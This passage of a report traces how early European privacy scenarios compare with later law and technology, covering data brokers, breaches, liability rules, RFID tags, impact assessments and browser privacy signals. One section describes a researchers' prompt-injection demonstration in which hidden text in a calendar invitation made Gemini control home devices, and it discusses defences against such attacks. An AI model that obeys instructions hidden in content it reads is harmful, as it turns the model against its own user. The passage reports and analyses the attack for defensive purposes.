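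European law has closed part of the gap. Since 2018 a separate directive has let people see and correct police data about them, although the police can refuse while an investigation must stay secret. The AI Act also forbids using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Neither rule would have protected Paul's promotion, because the police harmed his chances as soon as they asked his employer about him.

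In another of the team's stories, a business makes a mistake. A politician describes a friend who arrived at a hotel without a reservation. Big hotel chains check such guests against a blacklist of troublemakers and debtors, but searching all the data takes too long, so the system makes a suggestion after processing 5 percent of it. Experienced staff know how much to trust the suggestion. The friend dealt with an employee who didn't, and she spent the night in a dirty, dangerous hotel that charged twice as much, where somebody stole her suitcase. The chain corrected the mistake the next day, but she can't be sure that no trace of it remains.

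Something like this happened to Sergio Ramirez in 2011, when a California car dealer refused to sell him a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. It had put similar alerts in the files of more than 8,000 people, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses sue over the alerts, finding that the others had not yet suffered concrete harm.

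The team expected the hotel to escape liability, since the error could have come from any of several data suppliers. A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, helps with this problem. The court decided that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, subject to special protections, if a bank or shop relies on it heavily. The supplier of a hasty suggestion can therefore no longer simply blame the receptionist who followed it.

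### Theft by authorised staff

The Data Mining Corporation (DMC) collects data from hundreds of sources and sells the combined profiles back to many of them, including insurers, shops, police forces and intelligence agencies. In 2017 its directors learn that three employees have copied about 16 million records and flown to Costa Rica. DMC has fingerprint readers, iris scanners and cameras, and its staff must wear location implants as a condition of employment. But most of these measures guard against outsiders. Each thief was authorised to see part of the database, and together they could see nearly all of it.

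DMC's head of media relations wants to hide the theft from the police and the victims. He also worries clients will notice that the company, which sells predictions about people, failed to predict what its own staff would do. The Financial Times exposes the company after a wave of fraud and blackmail, and some victims are still trying to correct their records two years later. The US government rescues DMC because its security services depend on the company, and DMC's president leaves with $100 million.

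Some of this was already in the news when the team wrote it. In early 2005 the American data broker ChoicePoint admitted selling records on more than 140,000 people to criminals posing as businesses. David Wright of the SWAMI project, quoted in CORDIS's *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties*, said most people would be shocked by how much of their private information was already in the public domain.

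The closest match came from South Korea in January 2014. A man working for the Korea Credit Bureau, which rates people's creditworthiness, had copied the details of about 20 million card customers while helping three card companies detect fraud. He sold them to marketing firms, and police also arrested some of those firms' managers. Attackers breached Equifax, one of the three big American credit agencies, in 2017, the year in which the story is set. They were inside its systems from May to July, which includes the date of the fictional theft, 29 June, and took data on about 147 million people. Its chief executive left soon after the announcement with pay and shares that Fortune valued at up to $90 million. The attackers were outsiders who used a known flaw that Equifax had not repaired, so the case resembles the story more in scale than in method.

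In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber covered up a breach of data on 57 million users and drivers by paying two hackers $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. It did not disclose the breach for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime.

The team greatly overestimated the price of stolen profiles. DMC's security chief thinks the thieves can get $100 per person, or $1.6 billion in all. In 2024 a hacker offered 2.9 billion records from National Public Data, a Florida background-check company, for $3.5 million, or about a tenth of a cent each. Stolen profiles are cheap because so many copies exist, which also makes it difficult to trace where they came from.

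### Laundering data

DMC's directors also admit that some of their data came from illegitimate sources. In the Sebastianis' story, Maruja accepts a computer game offer that expires within the hour, just before a meeting. The website installs spyware that collects her personal data and preferences for sale. The team used the term "data laundering" for reselling illegally gathered data through a chain of firms, some of which soon disappear, until nobody can tell who collected them or how. The last buyer can then use the data as if they had been gathered legally.

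*Safeguards* proposes curbing the trade by regulating buyers. Anyone who acquires databases or large numbers of profiles would have to check carefully that they came from a legal source. The law could treat buyers who didn't as receivers of stolen goods. Buyers might also have to report their purchases to the data protection authority, and people who helped to launder data could face criminal penalties. This is sensible because the original collector is hard to find and may no longer exist, while the buyer can usually be found and fined.

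Germany came close to treating stolen data like stolen goods in 2015, when it made handling stolen data a crime with up to three years in prison. But a prosecutor must prove that the buyer intended to profit or do harm and at least accepted that the data might be stolen. The SWAMI rule would also have covered buyers who didn't ask whether it was stolen. Data protection law sometimes penalizes buyers who don't check what they are buying. In January 2024 the French regulator fined Foriou, a telemarketing company, 310,000 euros for calling people whose details it had bought from data brokers without making sure they had consented.

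In the United States, the FTC has imposed the duty on individual companies. Its 2024 order requires X-Mode, a broker of phone location data, to check that its suppliers obtained people's informed consent and to stop using data that fail the check. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a broader rule that would have treated many data brokers like credit agencies and limited who could buy from them and why, but it withdrew the proposal the following May. The SWAMI remedy is therefore weaker, because although careless buyers can face enforcement, regulators in most places have to catch them one at a time.

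California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents file one request to have their data deleted by every data broker registered in the state, more than 500 companies. The website for filing requests opened in January 2026. Since August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days, delete the data and stop selling new data about those people. A broker that ignores requests risks a fine of $200 a day for each.

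The EU has no comparable button. Europeans have a right to make any company delete their data, not just brokers, but they have to find and write to each one. California's system removes that work but doesn't solve the problem SWAMI described. It exempts public records and much of the data covered by federal credit and health laws, and it can't reach thieves or firms that never register. It also doesn't require brokers to show where their data came from.

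### Orders from a calendar invitation

In August 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated a different way to hack a smart home in *Invitation Is All You Need*. They hid text in a calendar invitation and sent it to someone who used Google's Gemini assistant. When the user later asked about the day's appointments, Gemini followed the hidden text as instructions. It turned off the lights in the flat, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler.

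The researchers had told Google about the problem in February. Google said it had no evidence that criminals had used the method, and introduced further protections before the demonstration became public. These include software that looks for suspicious instructions and a requirement that users confirm certain actions. Confirmation helps, but people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one too.

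Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email or invitation as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Training makes the attacks less likely to succeed, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem, like fraud against people, would probably never be fully solved.

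The SWAMI team did expect that connecting systems would create new weaknesses. CORDIS's *The potential dangers of Ambient Intelligence* gives the team's example of a customer whose connection to a bank passes through several networks, any of which might fail to protect it. In the Gemini demonstration, however, nobody had to break into a network, because the hijacked assistant was already authorised to control the lights and the boiler. DMC's three employees likewise had genuine access.

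An assistant with access to mail, money and doors is riskier than the same services kept apart, even though each permission may seem reasonable when the owner grants it. Paul's blackmailer can lock the house, but he needs Paul to click on the link, and Paul is suspicious enough to recognise blackmail. An assistant that reads Paul's mail for him might follow the link before he sees it. It could also look up when the house will be empty, pay a fake bill and unlock the door. Ricardo would not need a separate trick for each lock.

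In October 2025, Meta proposed a rule of thumb that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent could read strangers' emails and summarise them alongside its owner's calendar, but it couldn't also send money. The rule is simple and probably effective, but an always-on assistant that handles a person's mail needs all three abilities to be useful.

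A more technical defence resembles SWAMI's idea of checking where data came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no power to act, reads the outside text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break the rules, such as sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's email. The system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, against 84 percent without the protection, which is a modest loss for an assistant that can open the front door. But the rules have to be right, and the design doesn't stop a stranger's text from misleading the assistant about facts, such as the time of a meeting.

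### Who pays when software fails

If a stranger's message makes an assistant turn on a boiler and the flat floods, the owner may want compensation from the assistant's maker. The SWAMI team foresaw that this would be hard to get. Under ordinary liability law, a victim has to prove the damage, somebody's fault and the causal link between them, which is difficult when several companies may have contributed to one automatic action. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, so the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful. The EU had applied this principle to products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product.

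*Safeguards* describes an explicit strict liability rule for software as something lawmakers could consider, but objects that software is never free of defects and that the threat of claims could discourage experimental and life-saving applications. The team thought it might be better to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would have to show it was not at fault. It also wanted victims to be able to claim full compensation from the provider they had dealt with, which could then recover money from the others.

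The EU chose the stricter option in its new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems, even those that run in the cloud. Poor security can make a product defective, and the maker's liability isn't reduced if a hacker exploited the defect. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive adopts the software rule that SWAMI had raised as a possibility about twenty years earlier, but it weakens the reversed burden of proof, because the victim usually still has to show that a defect was likely.

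The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The owner of the flooded flat would have a claim if the assistant was defective, and so would Paul if the blackmailer had destroyed the family's photographs. Paul could not recover the 200 euros that Ricardo spent or the salary from his lost promotion, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or violations of privacy by themselves.

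The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped with some of these losses. It would still have required fault but let courts presume, in certain cases, that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. This was closer to what the SWAMI team preferred. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan now depends on national law and on rules about discrimination and data protection.

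After hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate. This is the reversed burden of proof that the team wanted for claims like those against DMC. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can be harm that deserves compensation. In the story, however, consumer groups sue DMC in London in one of Britain's first class actions. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked such a case against Google, on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, because each of them would have had to prove individual damage.

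The team suggested a remedy for this too, fixed damages for harms that are real but too small or too hard to value for anyone to sue over. California's privacy law, passed in 2018 and in force since 2020, lets victims of data breaches claim $100 to $750 each, since adjusted for inflation, if a company's poor security let thieves take certain kinds of unencrypted data. If all 16 million people in DMC's stolen files had been Californians, the company would have owed at least $1.6 billion, the amount its security chief thought the thieves could make.

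## Radio tags on products: the fear and the rules it produced

The three thieves at the Data Mining Corporation copied records they were authorised to see. In another SWAMI story, burglars also use a firm's customer records, but they find their victim through a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag in a blouse. Campaigners in several countries were already protesting against such tags in shops. No such burglary seems to have happened, but Europe's rules for tags helped prepare a legal duty that now applies to AI assistants.

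### The borrowed blouse

An RFID tag is a microchip with an antenna. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how it works in its *Working document on data protection issues related to RFID technology* (2005). A reader sends out a radio signal, and any tag in range sends back the data it stores. A passive tag has no battery and is powered by the signal, so it can still work decades after its manufacture. Clothes shops use passive tags, and a reader can pick up hundreds of them at a time from several metres away. A tag's number usually identifies an individual blouse, whereas a barcode is the same on every blouse of one style and size.

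In *Dark scenarios*, Maruja goes to the park wearing a blouse borrowed from her friend Claire. A gang reads the blouse's tag as she walks past and learns which shop sold it. The gang then hacks the shop's customer database and finds Claire's profile, which describes a well-off woman living alone in a rich part of the city. They assume the woman in the park is Claire, so her flat must be empty, and go to burgle it. But Claire is working at home, and they punch her in the face before taking her valuables.

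The plan requires a tag that still works after the sale, a shop that records who bought which blouse, and a database the gang can break into. The database matters most, because thieves with the whole customer list could choose rich victims without going near the park. From the tag they learn only that Claire is out, and it misleads them because it identifies the blouse and not the person wearing it. The story is therefore a better warning about shops' records than about tags. The fear was not new either. America's Future (2004) reported that privacy advocates expected burglars to list the contents of homes from the street, and it called such fears overstated.

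### Benetton and the Metro store

In spring 2003 the clothing company Benetton and Philips announced tags for Benetton's Sisley line. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, their press release described the tags as "imperceptible to the wearer" and designed to stay in the clothes for life. Katherine Albrecht, founder of the American group Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering (CASPIAN), warned that Benetton could link a buyer's name and credit card to the serial number in a sweater. Anyone with a reader and access to the database could then identify the wearer. This is the mechanism of the blouse story, about three years earlier.

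CASPIAN called for a boycott in all 120 countries where Benetton sold clothes. In April Benetton said that it had put no tags in its clothing and had not decided whether to use them.

The next dispute was at a supermarket in Rheinberg, Germany, where the retailer Metro was testing new technology. In February 2004 activists found tags in Metro's loyalty cards. In *Metro Store bows to pressure from anti-RFID activists* (Blau, 2004), Metro's spokesman said the cards were only for checking shoppers' ages before they watched film trailers, because German law bars children under 16 from some films. Metro went back to barcodes for the cards.

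The store also had a kiosk where shoppers could deactivate the tags on their purchases, but Kiosk Marketplace's *Consumer activists protest at German RFID test site* (2004) reports that activists found it did not fully deactivate them. The spokesman confirmed that the kiosk erased the product code but left the chip's serial number.

### Is a tag's number personal data?

European data protection law covers only information about an identified or identifiable person, and a tag's number identifies a product. If the number is not personal data, a shop has no duty under that law to tell customers about its tags and readers or to switch the tags off.

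The Article 29 Working Party argued that a tag's number could be personal data even if the shop never learned the customer's name. In its example, a man walks into a shop carrying tagged goods from other shops, and the shop scans the tags and stores their numbers. When he returns the next day, the shop detects one of the numbers again, because it belongs to the watch he always wears. The shop can use this number to keep a file on when he visits and what he carries, and can treat him accordingly.

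The regulators then asked for comments and received 34 replies, 16 of them from companies and trade organisations, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Results of the Public Consultation on Article 29 Working Document 105* (2005). Consumers and some universities thought tags on individual products would usually involve personal data, while most of the industry thought they would not. Several respondents accused the regulators of stretching the legal definition. Companies also warned that new legislation would put Europe at a disadvantage.

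The law has since moved towards the regulators' view. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), passed in 2016, lists RFID tags among the identifiers that can be used to recognise people. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about vehicle identification numbers. It held that such a number is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a specific person.

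By this reasoning, the blouse's number is personal data for the shop that recorded Claire's purchase, but probably not for a stranger who reads it once in the park. This is sensible, though it means nobody can tell from the tag alone whether the law applies. It also rightly makes the shop responsible for securing the database that the burglars needed.

### Switching tags off at the till

In *Safeguards*, the SWAMI team proposed that shops delete details such as the textile, price and designer from the tag when they sell clothes. This would not have helped Claire, because the gang only needed the link to the shop's records. The team's better proposal was to change the identifiers on tags that must keep working, such as those that help people find lost objects, so that the identifiers no longer match anything in the shop's database. Metro's kiosk had the same weakness as the first proposal,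 because it left the serial number on the tag, which was enough to recognise a man by his watch.

In the 2005 consultation, consumers, universities and security companies wanted shops to be able to disable tags permanently at the exit. Retailers strongly disagreed. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the implementation of privacy and data protection principles* (2009) mostly adopted the consumers' position. It recommended that retailers deactivate or remove their tags at the till, immediately and free of charge, unless the customer agrees to keep them working. It also recommended that customers be able to check that a tag is off.

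However, the Commission made a large exception. A retailer may leave the tags active if its own privacy assessment concludes that they pose no likely threat, although it must offer customers a free and easy way to disable them. The recommendation is also not binding, and the rule on disabling tags at the till applies only to retailers that use the tags themselves.

This safeguard has been weakened. The main standard for shop tags has included a command to disable them permanently since 2004, but no EU law requires shops to use it. Zara's owner, Inditex, at first put its tags in the hard plastic alarms that staff remove at the till, which had the effect the Commission wanted, but in 2023 it announced a move to chips sewn into the clothes. Other shops put the tag in the cardboard price label. Buyers cut these labels off anyway, which probably protects more people than the recommendation does.

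Apple adopted the idea of changing identifiers in 2021 for its AirTag, a Bluetooth device for finding lost keys and bags. An AirTag regularly changes the identifier it broadcasts, so a shop can't use it to recognise the owner as it could with the watch. This doesn't protect people who have had an AirTag hidden in their bag by someone else. Police soon received complaints from people followed in this way, and in 2024 Apple and Google introduced alerts about unknown trackers for both iPhones and Android phones. This is probably the best-documented case of people being tracked by small tags, but it involved tags that stalkers had bought for the purpose rather than tags that shops had left in clothes.

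### From tags to a general duty of assessment

The Commission also asked the industry to design a privacy impact assessment for RFID. In such an assessment, an organisation works out before launch how its system could harm people's privacy and what it will do about it. Canada and Britain already used such assessments, but the EU had no common method. According to SCL's *RFID* (2011), the data protection authorities were dissatisfied with the industry's first draft because it had no clearly defined approach to assessing risk and paid too little attention to tags that people carry after leaving the shop. The authorities endorsed a revised version in February 2011, and the digital rights group EDRi, in *RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework formally adopted*, called it a sound basis for assessing risks.

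Under the *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2011), a company must do a full assessment if its system processes personal information, and a smaller one if the risks are lower. The company describes the system and its data flows, lists the threats, and rates each by its likelihood and the harm it would do. It has to consider misuse by outsiders, especially if the tags keep working after the sale. Finally, it documents its protections and its conclusion. A clothes shop would probably have rated Claire's burglary as very harmful but very unlikely, and left its tags on.

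In a speech quoted by *Digital Agenda* (2011), Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner responsible, suggested that the framework could be a model for smart electricity meters and online behavioural advertising. The Commission published an assessment template for smart meters and grids in 2014. David Wright of the SWAMI project meanwhile worked on an EU-funded comparison of privacy impact assessments in different countries. Since May 2018, Article 35 of the GDPR has required an assessment for any use of personal data likely to create a high risk for people, whatever the technology. Tags were not the only reason for this duty, but they gave European regulators and companies their first shared practice at such assessments.

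An assessment under Article 35 must contain at least:

1. A systematic description of what the organisation will do with the data, and why.
2. An assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose.
3. An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.
4. The measures planned to deal with those risks.

Where appropriate, the organisation must also ask the people affected for their views. Neglecting the duty can bring fines of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. But the 2009 recommendation went further in two respects. The Commission wanted organisations to give the authorities every RFID assessment at least six weeks before launch, and to give the public a summary. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to consult the regulator beforehand only if its assessment shows that a high risk would remain, and it does not have to publish any of the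 assessment.

### The assessment of Snapchat's chatbot

The case of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, shows why the timing matters. In April 2023 Snap gave all its British users My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Britain had kept the Article 35 duty after leaving the EU, and that October its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before the launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. The regulator warned that it might order Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI. Snap wrote a much more detailed assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator accepted it and closed the case without a fine.

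The duty therefore made Snap examine the risks properly, but only after millions of people could already use the chatbot. Under a six-week rule, the regulator could have read the first assessment before any teenager used My AI.

Organizations that buy software can sometimes force a company to be more open, though individual users have no such bargaining power. In December 2024 SURF, which buys software for Dutch universities, published an assessment it had commissioned of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. SURF advised universities not to use Copilot for the time being, partly because Microsoft was not clear enough about the data it kept on users. Microsoft made changes, and SURF softened its advice in 2025.

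Always-on assistants will be harder to assess than either tags or chatbots. A company can describe on one page what a shop's tag reader does, but an agent such as a Dot can do almost anything its user's accounts allow. It is also hard to judge what data is necessary for a purpose as broad as helping someone with their life. People who write to the user face risks too, and a company is unlikely to ask for their views.

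### Billions of tags and little alarm

Tags are now far more common than when people protested against them. About 2.2 billion were sold in 2008, according to a Commission figure reported by Out-Law. The RAIN Alliance, an industry body, reports that four manufacturers shipped 42.7 billion chips in 2025 for just one type of tag, the one most clothes shops use. It estimates in *The Economic Value of RAIN Technology in Global Apparel Retail* (2026) that 35 to 50 percent of clothing in developed markets, by value, has a tag. Macy's and Decathlon tag everything they sell. Decathlon can now count a stockroom in an hour and a half, down from 40 hours.

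No burglary like Claire's appears to be on public record. In *Radio-Frequency Identification*, Frith, who studies communication, found no major scandal over tags in shops in the preceding ten years, and suggests that the protests may have frightened companies into handling the data more carefully. That may be part of the explanation, but burglars don't seem to use readers even in the United States, which has no general rule on disabling tags at the till. The simplest explanation is that thieves have easier ways to find an empty flat.

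Public attention also came too early. Frith notes that Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007, when few products had tags, and that the data from tags now seems minor compared with what companies collect from phones, browsers and credit cards. The tracking that regulators had illustrated with a watch happened through phones instead. In 2012 and 2013 the American department store Nordstrom tracked customers in some of its shops by their phones' Wi-Fi signals, and stopped after complaints. A phone is much better than a watch for linking a person to their file, because its owner takes it everywhere and it can send its location to companies that sell the data. Campaigners had concentrated on chips in products such as sweaters, which people could find and show at demonstrations.

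Much of the tracking that campaigners feared from tags did happen, but through phones, which replaced tags as the main source of data. The technology industry still treats the episode as a lesson in the harm false alarms do. In a 2006 debate with Albrecht, Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose's think tank, argued that opponents confused what "could" happen with what "will" (ITIF's *RFID* (2006) summarises the speech). He was right about the burglars. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) argues more broadly that privacy warnings routinely fail to come true, and that the fear discourages customers and leads to bad policy.

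There is little evidence that alarm slowed the spread of the tags themselves. Frith thinks it "possibly" did so in shops, but adds that early tags often worked less well than their makers had hoped. According to RFID Journal's *A Setback for RFID?* (2003), the boycott call had little effect on Benetton's plans to use tags in its supply chain, and Metro went on tagging pallets. If the RAIN Alliance is right that tags are now worth $7 to $12 billion a year to clothing retailers, even a short delay was costly. But that figure is an industry estimate for a mature technology, and the tags of 2004 were worth much less.

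The question of switching tags off may return. Phones that can read shop tags are already on sale to businesses, and the RAIN Alliance expects consumer models to follow. With one of those, Claire's burglars would no longer need special equipment to read her blouse, although they would still have to hack the shop. The EU is also introducing digital product passports, which will give buyers and recyclers information about a product's materials and history. Makers will be able to use RFID tags to carry these passports, but a tag can't do this if the shop has disabled it at the till.

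## Privacy rules that software can read

Europe's rules for tags relied partly on telling shoppers about the tags, and an impact assessment is also mostly a document for someone to read. Cranor's *Necessary But Not Sufficient* cites an estimate that an internet user would need 244 hours a year to read, just once, the privacy policy of every website she visited. Reading every notice would be hopeless in a street full of sensors, so several early authors proposed that software should read the notices and answer for its owner. This could work only if companies had a reason to honour the software's answers.

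### How pawS was meant to work

Langheinrich, in *A Privacy Awareness System for Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, presented a design called pawS in 2002. His model was road traffic, where signs tell drivers what to do and the police deal with those who ignore them. The system works in six steps:

1. A privacy beacon, a small transmitter, announces over a short-range wireless link what a place collects.
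2. The visitor's mobile device, her privacy assistant, picks this up. To save its battery, it passes the information to a program on the internet called her privacy proxy.
3. The proxy fetches the policy for each service and compares it with her preferences.
4. It accepts or declines each optional service. In Langheinrich's example it declines to be tracked, and the system disables the video camera's location tracking.
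5. If it accepts, both sides keep a numbered agreement. She can use the number later to inspect her data or, where the policy allows, to correct or delete them.
6. The place's database stores her data with a link to the agreed policy. Anyone who searches it must declare who they are, what they want the data for and how long they will keep them. The database withholds whatever does not match, logs the search, and deletes expired data every night.

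Few people would write detailed preferences, so Langheinrich suggested that a consumer group could publish ready-made ones. His policies used the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format published the same year by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. A P3P policy uses fixed terms to describe who collects which data and why, who receives the data, and how long they are kept.

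Suppose a company's meeting room records sound, and Ana, a visiting supplier, accepts recording only within certain limits. The room offers two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Ana's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minutes and staff training | Minutes | Minutes |
| Recipients | The company | The company | The company |
| Kept for | Two years | 30 days | At most 30 days |

Ana's proxy rejects A and accepts B. Two weeks later the marketing department searches the database for suppliers' remarks. The declared purpose does not match the policy on Ana's data, so the search returns nothing of hers, and the attempt appears in a log that she can read. After 30 days the database deletes the recording.

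The example also shows that a microphone picks up everybody, whereas a tracking camera can ignore one person. If Ana's neighbour wants policy A, the room has to refuse him, overrule her or remove her voice from his copy. The database also loses control of the minutes if an employee pastes them into an email. Langheinrich knew that data could easily be separated from their rules. He expected companies to like a database that automatically kept their privacy promises, and wanted the law to deal with the rest.

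The visitor could not decline security cameras or other compulsory data collection. In those cases, her assistant would only record who had collected what, so that she or a consumer group could hold the collectors to their statements. Langheinrich had built the proxies and the database by then, but had only simulated the beacon and had not yet tested whether people found the system useful.

### Policies that stick to the data

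"Sticky policies" address the problem of the pasted minutes by making the rules travel with the data from one organisation to the next. In *Sticky Policies*, Pearson and Casassa Mont describe a strong version they developed at Hewlett-Packard. Ana's software would encrypt the recording and attach her policy. It would then lock the encryption key, together with a digital fingerprint of the policy, so that only a "trust authority" could open it. A consulting firm that received the file would have to ask this authority for the key and promise to respect the 30 days. The authority could also check the firm against a blacklist or inspect its software. It would then log the promise and release the key. If anyone had altered the policy, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

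In *Safeguards*, the SWAMI team similarly wanted tamper-resistant rules to stay attached to personal data for as long as anyone transmitted, stored or processed it, and wanted audits to remain possible after the data was deleted.

Once the firm has the key, however, it can read the data, and the scheme cannot stop an employee from copying them. It can only provide evidence of who broke a promise. Companies do use a similar method for their own documents. Microsoft's office software can encrypt a file, check with a server who may open it and set an expiry date. Here the organisation that wants the protection also chooses the software. Ana can't choose the software of everyone who handles her voice data, and no law makes them install hers, so the safeguard has not been adopted for personal data.

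### Law built into devices

The legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops took the idea further in *A Vision of Ambient Law*, a 2007 report for the FIDIS network. Ambient law would build rules into the technology rather than print them and leave enforcement for later. For example, a car would not start if it detected a drunk driver. They conceded that ambient intelligence could not develop at all under the data protection law of the time, because it contradicted principles such as data minimisation and informed consent. They still wanted people to be protected, and envisioned a personal device that would learn when its owner was happy to go along with her surroundings and when she wanted to be asked. The device would also explain in plain terms how those surroundings were profiling her.

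Two scenarios in the FIDIS report illustrate extremes to avoid. In one, providers manipulate people without their knowledge or any means of redress. In the other, users control so much that the environment is rather stupid. The report admits that the tools were "largely theoretical" and that building a rule into technology does not make it legitimate.

Ambient law has arrived in a weakened form. Since July 2024 every new car in the EU has needed a standard connection for an alcohol lock, but not the lock itself. The GDPR likewise requires companies to build data protection into their systems but mostly lets them decide how.

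The SWAMI team also wanted people to learn what others had inferred from their data, as well as which data those others held. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. This remedy is also weaker than Hildebrandt and Koops's device, which would have told her unprompted, because she had to know about the decision, ask for an explanation and go to court.

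### Why P3P failed

The first plans for P3P were closer to pawS than the published standard was. Browsers were to negotiate with websites, but the designers dropped this because it was complicated, industry was not interested, and they feared it would not benefit consumers. The other gap was also clear early on. In its draft specification, W3C (2000) acknowledged that P3P has no technical means of making sites follow their policies.

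Microsoft gave websites a reason to use P3P in 2001, when Internet Explorer 6 began to reject many third-party cookies, such as those from advertisers, if they lacked an acceptable "compact policy". A compact policy was a string of short codes that summarised what a site did with its cookies. But the browser only checked for combinations of codes on a list of unacceptable ones, so it accepted policies made up of meaningless codes.

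*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Under Internet Explorer's default settings, 98 percent of the invalid policies left the sites' cookies unblocked. Amazon's policy was the made-up code "AMZN", and Facebook's was at one point "HONK". Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy, which a Microsoft support page recommended as a way to avoid the blocking.

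People disagree about why P3P failed. Rigo Wenning, W3C's lawyer, told Out-Law that the big failure was in not convincing browser makers, who had all this information but showed users nothing. Cranor, who helped develop P3P, puts more weight on missing incentives and enforcement. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a legally binding statement, but by June 2012 none had publicly taken action over a false one. The two explanations are compatible. In one of Cranor's experiments, 89 people bought goods with their own credit cards, and a significant number paid extra to shop at sites with better policies when the search results displayed a privacy rating. So there was some demand for privacy, but most browsers hid the information, and nobody punished companies that made it up. W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006.

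### Do Not Track

The next signal, Do Not Track, was much simpler. Proposed in 2009, it let a browser tell every site that its user preferred not to be tracked. Every major browser adopted it, but according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, no law ever made it binding. The specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), explicitly leaves open what a recipient must do to comply.

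The advertising industry could decide which Do Not Track signals to honour. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, the industry's self-regulatory alliance announced that its members need not honour it, since users had not chosen it. The final specification also requires the signal to reflect a user's deliberate choice. W3C ended the project in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted it.

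### Global Privacy Control and its legal force

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which started in 2020, is technically almost the same thing. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a one-bit signal that a browser sends to every site it contacts. But a business in California must obey it, because the state's privacy law lets people stop companies from selling or sharing their personal information, and its regulations make the signal a valid way to do so.

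The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) explains what California requires of a business that receives one of these signals. Within 15 business days, the business must stop selling and sharing data linked to the browser or device, including pseudonymous profiles, and data linked to the person's account if she is logged in. If the signal conflicts with a setting she chose on the site, the business must follow the signal, though it may ask her to reconsider. It must also display whether it has honoured the signal. At least eleven other states have similar requirements, and Louisiana will join them in January 2027 and Vermont a year later.

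California has enforced the rule since 2022, when the cosmetics chain Sephora settled the first case. Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions* reports a $2.75 million settlement with Disney and ABC in February 2026, which was the largest under the law at that point and equal to about 15 minutes of Disney's revenue.

Compliance is therefore poor. In a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, Google ignored the signal in 86 percent of cases, Rijo reports. webXray, which ran the audit, estimated that fines for all the sites at fault could total billions of dollars, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026). *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends concentrating enforcement on big publishers.

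Some of the failures occur later, as the user's choice passes from the website to advertisers. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, studied an advertising industry format meant to carry that choice. They found that some choices were lost on the way and that advertisers did not always respect those that arrived. Sticky policies were designed to solve this problem.

From 1 January 2027 browser makers will have to let Californians send such a signal. This will address both explanations for the failure of P3P, Wenning's about browser makers and Cranor's about websites, because both groups will have a legal duty. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would name GPC and require businesses to honour a signal before they load the trackers used to sell data. It is taking comments until 20 January 2027.

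GPC can express far less than a pawS policy, however. Ana can use it to tell a company not to sell her voice, but not to specify "minutes only" or "30 days", so the company could keep the recording for two years and still comply. Negotiation by software has therefore survived only as a single fixed refusal, a weakened version of what Langheinrich proposed.

### Consent signals in Europe

A signal that only refuses tracking is less useful in the EU, where companies generally need consent before they track people online. A signal that replaced the cookie banner would have to express consent as well as refusal. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) describes how the organization tried to adapt Do Not Track for this purpose a few months before it closed the project.

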